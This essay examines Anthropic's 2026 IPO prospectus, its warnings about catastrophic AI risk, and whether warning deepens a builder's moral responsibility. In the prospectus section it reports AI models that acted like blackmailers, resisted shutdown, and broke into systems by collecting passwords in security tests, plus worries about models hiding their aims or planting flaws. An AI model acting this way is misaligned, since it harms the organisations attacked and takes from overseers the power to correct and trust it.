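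Amodei partly accepts this. He wrote in September that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology, and that slower progress would allow more time for public deliberation. But he does not think the institutions that have to deliberate are quick. In June he had compared them to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. If he is right about Congress, lawmakers would need a delay many times longer than Anthropic's six-week training delay in November to decide anything.

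## Anthropic's prospectus, where the warning carries legal liability

Unlike the rest of the public, people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 received a written account of the dangers that they could sue over if it misled them. A company must file this account, called a prospectus, with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. If the prospectus contains a false statement or omits something that would matter to an investor, the company may have to pay for the losses that follow. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to list every danger they can think of, but also to describe each one mildly, since alarming language may put off buyers. So a prospectus helps show which dangers a company considers too risky to omit, but it is a poor guide to how frightened its executives are.

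The State of AI, a news site, observed in September that existential risk had for five years been "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, but that the company's officers and directors would now have to sign a description of it. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), business reporters wondered how the company's lawyers would word the possibility of ending civilization.

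### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's answer, filed on October 26, was one long, careful sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that, without appropriate safeguards, very advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It adds that the danger is greatest if people misuse or copy such systems, make weapons of them, or let them act with little supervision.

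Anthropic was more direct about its own models. It told investors that the most capable ones had already shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards were "incomplete". According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. Four of its models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. One found a password, gained administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models had aims beyond their assigned tasks.

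The company's reliance on Claude creates a further danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work, plant weaknesses in future models, or lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls". Models have also become better at hiding their aims, so Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". The company might only notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress after it had happened.

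Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Insurers were already avoiding much smaller losses. By April, state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies (CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, 2026). Victims have to rely on the company's own money for whatever insurance doesn't cover. Amodei had said in September that a swarm of AI agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before the share sale, Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and roughly $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). After a disaster of the size Amodei described, many victims would probably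 never recover their losses.

### September's warnings in legal language

Six weeks before the filing, Amodei and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had discussed the same dangers without a prospectus to worry about.

| Subject | What they said in September | What Anthropic wrote in October |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade | "Concerns have been raised" about existential risks |
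| Control | Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Its ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
| Rogue agents | Amodei feared that a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | AI systems could act harmfully "independently and at scale" |
| Speed | Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down | Progress could outrun safety measures and "adversely affect our business" |

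The right-hand column doesn't contradict the middle one, but the October statements could also be true if everyone at Anthropic thought the danger remote. Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. His point about the grammar is good, because "Concerns have been raised" leaves out who raised them. An investor learns from that sentence that somebody at Anthropic is worried, but not that the chief executive and the head of alignment research are.

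Some of the caution is reasonable. Hubinger was speaking for himself, and a company can't reasonably adopt one employee's guess as its official forecast. If Anthropic had printed Amodei's 25 percent, it would have had to defend a number nobody knows how to calculate. But the sentence is softer than what the company's leaders say elsewhere, so it falls short of candor even if everyone who signed it was sincere.

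The mention of extinction is also weak evidence that Anthropic's executives were sincere. Whatever they believed, the company would have struggled to justify omitting the subject to a court after so many public warnings.

The mild wording counts somewhat against the charge of marketing by fear. A prospectus is supposed to help sell shares, so if talk of extinction excited investors, Anthropic could have included more of it. The founders came closer to a sales pitch in their letter to shareholders, where they wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". The Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) suggests that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point. On that view, the founders advertised power and caution together,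 while lawyers wrote the frightening details.

### Slowing down, and who could insist on it

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will respond to the danger by letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Yet Amodei had called this feedback loop the main reason AI was advancing so quickly and needed to slow down.

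A company can, without contradicting itself, want a limit for everyone and expect to lose if it alone obeys one. But people who bought shares because of that plan now have a reason to object to a pause. Mills similarly argues that investor pressure to beat competitors could increasingly conflict with Anthropic's safety commitments.

The voting rules give the founders some protection from that pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that a special share gives the company's seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders to force either a faster or a slower pace. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

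Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals. It was evidently willing to do more alone than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus, though he had also thought the company was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### Harm to investors and harm to everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company describes catastrophes, lost jobs and rogue agents only as possible harms to itself. He is right about how the document reads. In one passage, Anthropic considers a hidden flaw that passes from one generation of Claude to the next and gets worse each time, and the harm it names is that its ability to release "useful AI models could be adversely affected". Carpenter (2026),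 in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, ridicules the passage as comic understatement.

Chakravorti and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, which records who was harmed by each. He compared it with Anthropic's prospectus and found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions loss of skills. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to people other than shareholders. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. These harms are real, but the Dutch case predates Claude and the Kenyan worker was labeling for OpenAI, so Anthropic would have little reason to disclose either to its shareholders.

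The obvious reply is that a prospectus is meant to warn investors. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist whom Ortutay quotes, says the rules require a company to set out its risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. Chakravorti concedes this when he traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, after which investors needed to know what could go wrong for them. Nobody thinks a drug company wrongs its patients when its prospectus warns shareholders that a failed trial could hurt the stock but leaves side effects to the leaflet in the box.

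That reply defends the document well, but Anthropic's public still needs a leaflet. The company's risk reports partly meet that need. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity, and to issue a periodic statement of how it has served those people. Chakravorti says that what Anthropic has published so far describes effort rather than results. An improved statement would be the natural place for the warnings he wants.

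In either document, the threat of a lawsuit gives the least incentive to be honest about the worst outcome, human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

### The Pentagon dispute and the price of warning

Anthropic listed its own outspokenness among the risks. It told investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation", so it recognized that a warning can expose it to legal claims as well as protect it from them. It also warned that its positions on AI safety could make it a political target. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the consequences could include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic said it still expected to keep speaking out.

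Anthropic's most damaging dispute so far began over military use of its models. After months of negotiation, the company refused to let the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, use them for all lawful purposes, because it would not accept mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department also labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation the government rarely applies to American companies. According to *AI, at a Crossroads*, the designation barred Pentagon contractors from using Claude.

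Anthropic sued. In August a federal district court largely agreed, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation. By the time of the filing, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whoever won, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases.

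The ban and the label are strong evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice business to limit how people use its models, but much weaker evidence that it believes its warnings about catastrophe. Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's terms while continuing to warn about extinction, and another company could have refused them without ever mentioning extinction. A person who fears losing control of AI has an extra reason not to arm it, but surveillance and autonomous weapons would also trouble many people who have no such fear.

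The harm to Anthropic from the warnings themselves is harder to measure and seems smaller. Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?* reports that White House officials and competitors have argued that Anthropic exaggerates the worst cases to slow its rivals. In September, the month Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Trump called him a "perfect little angel." Ridicule from a president can hurt a company that needs his government's approval, but nobody has shown how much business Anthropic lost because of it. Anthropic also told investors about a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the chance that export controls on its models might return. Those troubles could have several causes, so it would be unfair to attribute them all to the warnings.

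The warnings may have hurt Anthropic in Washington, but they did not keep investors away. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, the most in history. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day, though the main American stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. This doesn't show that the warnings attracted buyers, since Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $75 billion in June after writing far less about risk.

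### What other companies tell their investors

Ortutay counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, which has more than 250 pages. Mills found that Anthropic's risk section was the longest among the technology companies she compared, at 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600. But length is a crude measure, since the second-longest section, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, a technology few people expect to cause a catastrophe. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

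The content is more unusual. Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in a prospectus. If she is right, SpaceX's June prospectus did not go as far, despite Musk's public warnings about AI. Musk or his lawyers may think such warnings belong in interviews and not in a financial document. But a SpaceX shareholder who wanted to know what Musk believes about AI would learn more from his interviews than from the prospectus.

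The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2025 that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies reported at least one significant AI risk in their filings, up from 12 percent in 2023. The most common was damage to reputation. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports by American-listed companies of all sizes. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024, but many of the disclosures were generic or gave little detail about how the company was reducing the risk. Most of these companies buy AI or compete with it, so they have less to disclose than a company that builds frontier models. Even so, Anthropic's account of a model stealing passwords is far more specific than the usual sentence about reputation.

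OpenAI would make the best comparison, but it has filed only a confidential draft prospectus, and Parekh expects it to sell shares in 2027. Its lawyers will have to decide how to handle Altman's 2015 warning about the survival of humanity. If the final prospectus omits extinction, investors could fairly ask whether Altman has changed his mind.

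## Whether having warned lessens or deepens responsibility

Anthropic's concern about having its public statements cited in court also raises a moral question. If a company's frontier model causes a disaster, the company's earlier warnings could count in its favor, because it told people the truth, or against it, because it knew what it was risking.

### Four drivers at a bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with two family members. The bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman's decision to release GPT-5, and points out that the driver at least asks his passengers.

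Suppose four other drivers approach the bridge and none of them asks. The first has not noticed that the bridge is lifting and drives on. The second has noticed, says nothing and accelerates. The third tells his passengers that there is a 1 percent chance they will all die, and accelerates. The fourth gives his passengers the same warning and brakes.

A driver who doesn't notice that a bridge is up did nothing wrong if the warning lights had failed on a dark night, but if he was reading his phone, he should have known. A driver who sees that the bridge is up and drives on is worse than either, because he knowingly chose the danger for his passengers. A driver who suspects that the bridge is up and looks away to avoid finding out is hardly better than the one who saw it. An AI company that skips a test because it fears the result is in much the same position as the driver who looks away.

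The third driver is less to blame than the second, though how much less depends on what his passengers can do. If they can argue with him or pull the handbrake, the warning might save them. If he has locked the doors and isn't listening, his honesty does them little good.

The third driver is harder to compare with the first. He is more to blame than a careful driver who had no way of knowing, but the passengers might prefer to ride with him because they would at least have a chance to stop him. People who praise AI executives for speaking up and people who condemn them can both be right, since the first group is often thinking of how useful the warnings are and the second of how much the executives knew.

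The fourth driver makes the best choice in a taxi, because the taxi stops when he brakes. AI development continues when one company stops, so the fourth builder's choice is harder to judge. If the responsible-builder argument is correct, he leaves the work to somebody worse, and the third may have made the better choice. If it is wrong, the fourth is the only one who knew the danger and did what he should. Even he cannot take back the research he published or undo the training he gave his staff before he stopped.

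### Deceiving people and endangering them

The second driver commits two wrongs. He deceives his passengers about a risk, and he exposes them to it without a good enough reason. The third driver commits only the latter wrong.

People can easily miss this difference when the speaker is impressively frank. A landlord who tells his tenants that the boiler leaks poisonous gas and then refuses to repair it has deceived nobody. But if the boiler kills someone, his honesty will not excuse him, and most people would be angrier with him than with a landlord who did not know about the leak.

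A warning removes the wrong of deception only to the extent that it is candid. If executives soften in public what they fear in private, as Jacob Coxon alleged when he resigned from Anthropic, some deception remains. Silence can also deceive people who depend on someone else to tell them about a danger, as insulation workers depended on the asbestos manufacturers.

A warning can also reduce the second wrong if it makes people safer. Tenants who know about the boiler are in less danger if they can afford to move out. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos similarly gave defenders a head start on repairs. Most warnings about extinction give no such help to people, who did not consent to the danger and cannot escape it.

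### What a warning proves

Criminal law offers a precise way to rank people by what they knew. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, which many state legislatures have drawn on, defines four states of mind. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks them from most to least culpable: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently.

A person causes a death purposely if that is his aim, and knowingly if he is practically certain that his conduct will cause it. Dario Amodei's 25 percent is far from practical certainty, so the relevant category is recklessness. Under section 2.02, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in the actor's situation, considering the purpose of the actor's conduct and the circumstances he knows about.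 A negligent person runs the same kind of risk without being aware of it, although he should be.

The best argument that warning deepens responsibility is that awareness of a risk turns negligence into recklessness, and a public warning is strong evidence of awareness. An executive who has put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent cannot later claim he was unaware of the danger.

But an executive who held the same belief and stayed silent would be just as reckless, and a court could find that from his emails. The warning makes recklessness easier to prove, but it doesn't make the conduct worse.

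| Builder | Deceives people? | Endangers people? | State of mind, if the risk is unjustifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the risk | No | Yes | Negligent if his ignorance is a gross lapse, otherwise blameless |
| Knows and stays silent | Yes, if they rely on him to tell them | Yes | Reckless |
| Knows, warns and continues | No, if the warning is candid | Yes | Reckless, with better evidence |
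| Knows, warns and stops | No | No longer | Neither, once he has stopped |

The code's definition is awkward for people who think the warnings are only marketing, because an executive who does not believe what he says about extinction is not consciously disregarding that risk. He would be a liar, and perhaps negligent, but he would have a defense to the charge of recklessness that a sincere executive lacks. The private emails and early writings showing that Altman and Amodei did not invent their fear are also the best evidence that they were aware of the danger.

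Technical documents may be better evidence than interviews of what a company foresaw about a particular model. Häggström points to the report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. It concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that fully characterizing such risks would take further research. OpenAI released the model anyway. Häggström compares this to a Manhattan Project study of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicists thought it very unlikely, but ended by calling further work "highly desirable". (Their report is dated 1946, a year after the first test, so that sentence can't prove what they had written down beforehand.)

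The atmosphere did not ignite and GPT-4 did not escape human control, but neither result shows that going ahead was justified. The taxi driver would be reckless every time, even though 99 out of 100 attempts would end in a safe landing.

### Who has to justify the risk

Knowingly taking a large risk is reckless only if the risk is also unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* reprints an explanation by the scholar in charge of drafting the code. He wrote that someone with a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, may create even a substantial risk without being reckless.

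Two people could therefore agree about everything Amodei knew and still disagree about whether he is reckless. One might think that the benefits of AI and the progress of less careful rivals justify the gamble, while the other thinks they fall far short of justifying it. They disagree about marginal risk and about whether "someone else would" is an excuse, and the warning settles neither question. The code also requires a risk that the person's own conduct creates, whereas Amodei's 25 percent is the risk from everyone's AI.

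Some recent writers respond that the burden of proof lies with developers. Häggström thinks developers should demonstrate convincingly before each release that the risk is small, and he judges that they have "utterly failed" to do so. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) reaches a similar position from evolution. It argues that general intelligence may do a species little good in the long run, or even harm it, and that some of the dangers come from intelligence itself and not from mistakes in building it. If so, aligning a system's goals with human values would not be enough, and its builders would owe a justification beyond "we can, therefore we should". The evolutionary argument is speculative, since humans are the only species that has built a technological civilization. But a reader can reject it and still think that people who might cause an irreversible disaster should have to justify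 the attempt.

The legal argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is closest to the case of an executive who warns. Some scholars have considered reducing human responsibility for what AI does, because nobody can predict all of a system's abilities when designing it. The paper rejects this because designers know they cannot predict the effects, and it holds that those who proceed despite a grave risk should bear "heightened responsibility". This seems right as a reply to anyone who pleads uncertainty, since known uncertainty is a reason for care. Proceeding may still be justified, as it can be for a surgeon who tries an untested operation on a dying patient despite a grave risk that he can't measure.

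The burden of proof would be very hard for the companies to meet. Häggström doubts that their safety tests can ever show a low risk, partly because no finite set of tests covers every situation, and partly because a sufficiently capable model could deceive its testers. If he is correct, asking for proof of safety amounts to asking for a halt until somebody invents better methods. He would presumably welcome such a halt. A developer could object that nobody could have proved recombinant DNA safe in 1975 either, though biologists then could at least begin with weakened bacteria in sealed rooms.

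Häggström also warns against judging each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. If every new model carried that risk, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass 50 percent with the 35th model. A company may be right that each of its releases carries a small risk and still contribute to a total risk that no reasonable person would approve.

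### What a warning gives other people

Warnings deserve credit because they give people time to prepare, give legislators a reason to act, and open the company that issued them to scrutiny. After Coxon and Amodei spoke out in September 2026, politicians in two countries proposed new limits within days.

One might argue that once the public and its government know, part of the responsibility passes to them. In the survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible various groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most of them. One expert argued that the people affected lack the power to reduce the risks, so holding them responsible would misplace the blame.

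The experts rated who ought to deal with a danger, not who deserves blame for creating it. Still, their ratings show why warning a government doesn't relieve a company of its duty. One party can become more responsible without making another less so. If Congress ignores a clear warning, Congress has failed, but a company that knew this and carried on is no less responsible for its own model.

The credit an executive gets for warning should also depend on whether they let the warning lead to action. A company that calls for regulation and then lobbies against a strong law undoes much of the good its warning did. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 deserves criticism on those grounds, but the company's decision to admit outside evaluators the same month counts in its favor.

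### The risk of rewarding silence

If people condemn the executive who warns and overlook the one who says nothing, other executives will learn to say nothing. Musk's company published far less about risk before its share sale than Anthropic did, so journalists had less to quote.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, describes a legal form of this problem in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He broadly favors using negligence lawsuits to govern AI, partly because they let courts consider the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. But he expects the fear of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. That is especially troubling because society relies heavily on developers to discover those risks.

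*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic. It draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers. The two views are compatible if they apply to different dangers. A record of finding and fixing a flaw helps to show that a company took care. But if nobody knows how to remove a danger, the record mainly shows that the company knew about it. Loss of control is a danger of this second kind, so companies may have the strongest incentive to stay quiet about the risk that the public most needs to hear about.

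Excusing everyone who warns would be a mistake. A builder who stays silent endangers people just as much and also deceives them, so he already deserves more blame than one who warns. Silence saves him money because he often escapes detection. Suppose that after an accident a company that had warned would owe $1 billion, while a company that had hidden the danger would owe $2 billion if outsiders found out and nothing if they did not. If outsiders discover one concealment in four, the silent company can expect to pay only $500 million. Concealment stops being cheaper once outsiders detect at least half of it.

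Protection for employees who speak up would help with this, as would auditors with access to internal documents. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits after the fact are inadequate and that government bodies or neutral experts should check in advance whether companies are investigating the risks properly. A company could then not avoid knowing about a danger by not investigating it.

### How people judge someone who confesses

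Lawyers and publicists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals damaging information about himself before anyone else does. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2025) tested the tactic in six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. In the main experiment, 201 students read about a politician who opposed corruption but whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician himself.

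On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated his trustworthiness at 3.8 on average if the committee exposed him, 4.8 if he confessed, and 5.6 if he also explained why he was coming forward. Across all six experiments, the benefit of confessing was real but small. The correlation with trust was 0.13, so whether the news came from the person himself or from someone else accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in trust.

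Other research suggests that the benefit depends on the audience. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that the tactic worked when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. AI companies cannot count on such an audience, since about a quarter of Americans see warnings from AI company leaders as marketing. In *Softening the blow* (2014), admitting bad news first helped companies with a poor reputation but made no difference to those with a good one. On that evidence, a company known for caution might gain less from admitting bad news first than its critics assume.

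These experiments concern a wrong that is already over. In the main one, the politician had even returned the money. An AI executive describes a danger that he is still creating, so a closer test would have the politician announce that he plans to keep accepting illegal donations. That announcement probably wouldn't earn him much trust.

### Hypocrites who admit it

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) came closer to the executives' situation in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, which studied people who condemn what they themselves do. The researchers proposed that hypocrites offend us because their condemnation falsely suggests that they behave well. *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes their five studies. In the first, 619 people read short stories about misconduct, such as an athlete taking banned drugs. Participants thought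 better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they didn't know how that character behaved.

In the third study, people thought worse of a hypocrite, who called illegal music downloading wrong and then did it, than of a liar, who falsely denied doing it. Average ratings were about 32 for hypocrites, 36 for liars and 45 for people who did wrong without commenting on it. The fourth study added "honest hypocrites", who condemned the behavior but admitted that they sometimes did it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth study, confessing to an unrelated wrong of equal seriousness did not help hypocrites.

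A later replication of the third study, with 338 people, again found that hypocrites and liars scored well below silent wrongdoers. The small gap between hypocrites and liars was no longer statistically reliable, though the sample was too small to test it well. The replication did not include honest hypocrites, the group that matters most here.

An executive who says that frontier AI is dangerous, and openly builds it, resembles an honest hypocrite. Nobody who hears Amodei's warnings thinks he refrains from building it. But a warning can also suggest that the speaker is unusually careful. If that impression is false, admitting that he builds AI does not correct it. By the logic of the fifth study, he would have to admit specific ways his own company is not careful enough. Evan Hubinger did something like this when he wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

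The findings offer executives only limited comfort. People judged honest hypocrites no more harshly than silent wrongdoers, but there is no sign that they judged them more leniently. The misconduct was also ordinary, and people may judge someone who endangers billions quite differently. Studies of how people assign blame also can't establish who deserves it.

Explaining oneself may even carry a penalty. *On being honest about dishonesty* (2023) found in six studies with 3,545 participants that openly flexible views about honesty can harm a speaker more than hypocrisy does. "This is dangerous, but in our circumstances it is right to continue" is also a flexible view, but it concerns risk rather than lying, so the result may not apply.

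Good works can seem hypocritical for a similar reason. In research that The Psychologist described, people found it more hypocritical for a tobacco employee to donate to lung cancer research than to an animal charity. In a second study, 409 participants tended to see good deeds that clashed with a person's job as attempts to relieve guilt. Many people probably see an AI company's safety research the same way. That would explain why they so readily accuse such companies of seeking moral cover, but it isn't evidence that the accusation is true, since lung cancer research is useful whoever pays for it.

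### Whether warning makes people less careful

A warning might also change the person who gives it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the details. The experimenters had 147 Carnegie Mellon students estimate the value of coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer their estimates were to the true value. Some advisers were also paid for accuracy, while others earned more if the estimator guessed too high.

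| What the adviser was paid for | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high estimate | No | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosure made the biased advisers add another $4 to their suggestions. Estimators seemed to discount the advice more once they knew about the conflict, but only by about $2.50. (The average estimate in the last row is nearly right, but individual guesses were further off.)

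Cain and his co-authors suggested that advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and may also feel morally licensed to mislead because the listener "has been warned". In a second study, 261 people estimated house prices, and disclosure raised the prices suggested by conflicted advisers from about $236,000 to $255,000. Sunita Sah later repeated that study and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. She found little or no effect on how people used the advice, though in the two studies combined, advice recipients ended up with less money after disclosure. Her earlier experiments had found that disclosure made advisers less biased in some contexts.

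Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, think the more encouraging experiments on disclosure were unrealistic. In several of them, disclosure worked when listeners could tell that an adviser had lied and could punish him, whereas most real bias is unintentional and hard to prove. Likewise, nobody can prove that an AI executive's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is biased, because nobody knows the true probability.

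The experimenters, however, required the advisers to disclose a financial interest, while AI executives mostly disclose a danger and choose to do so. The coin-jar study therefore doesn't show that warning about AI makes anyone reckless, but it is a reason to watch for a company that relaxes its precautions because it has been open about the risk. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause while publishing long accounts of its models' dangers, but competition explains that at least as well as moral licensing does.

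Executives' financial interests also affect how listeners should use their warnings. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. It concludes that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition between AI companies is less likely to help, because most people at risk are not choosing between them. The law professor Christopher Robertson found that compulsory disclosure does improve laypeople's decisions when they can also consult an unbiased adviser. For AI, unbiased advisers would be researchers with no stake in any of the companies and enough access to the models to contradict the executives.
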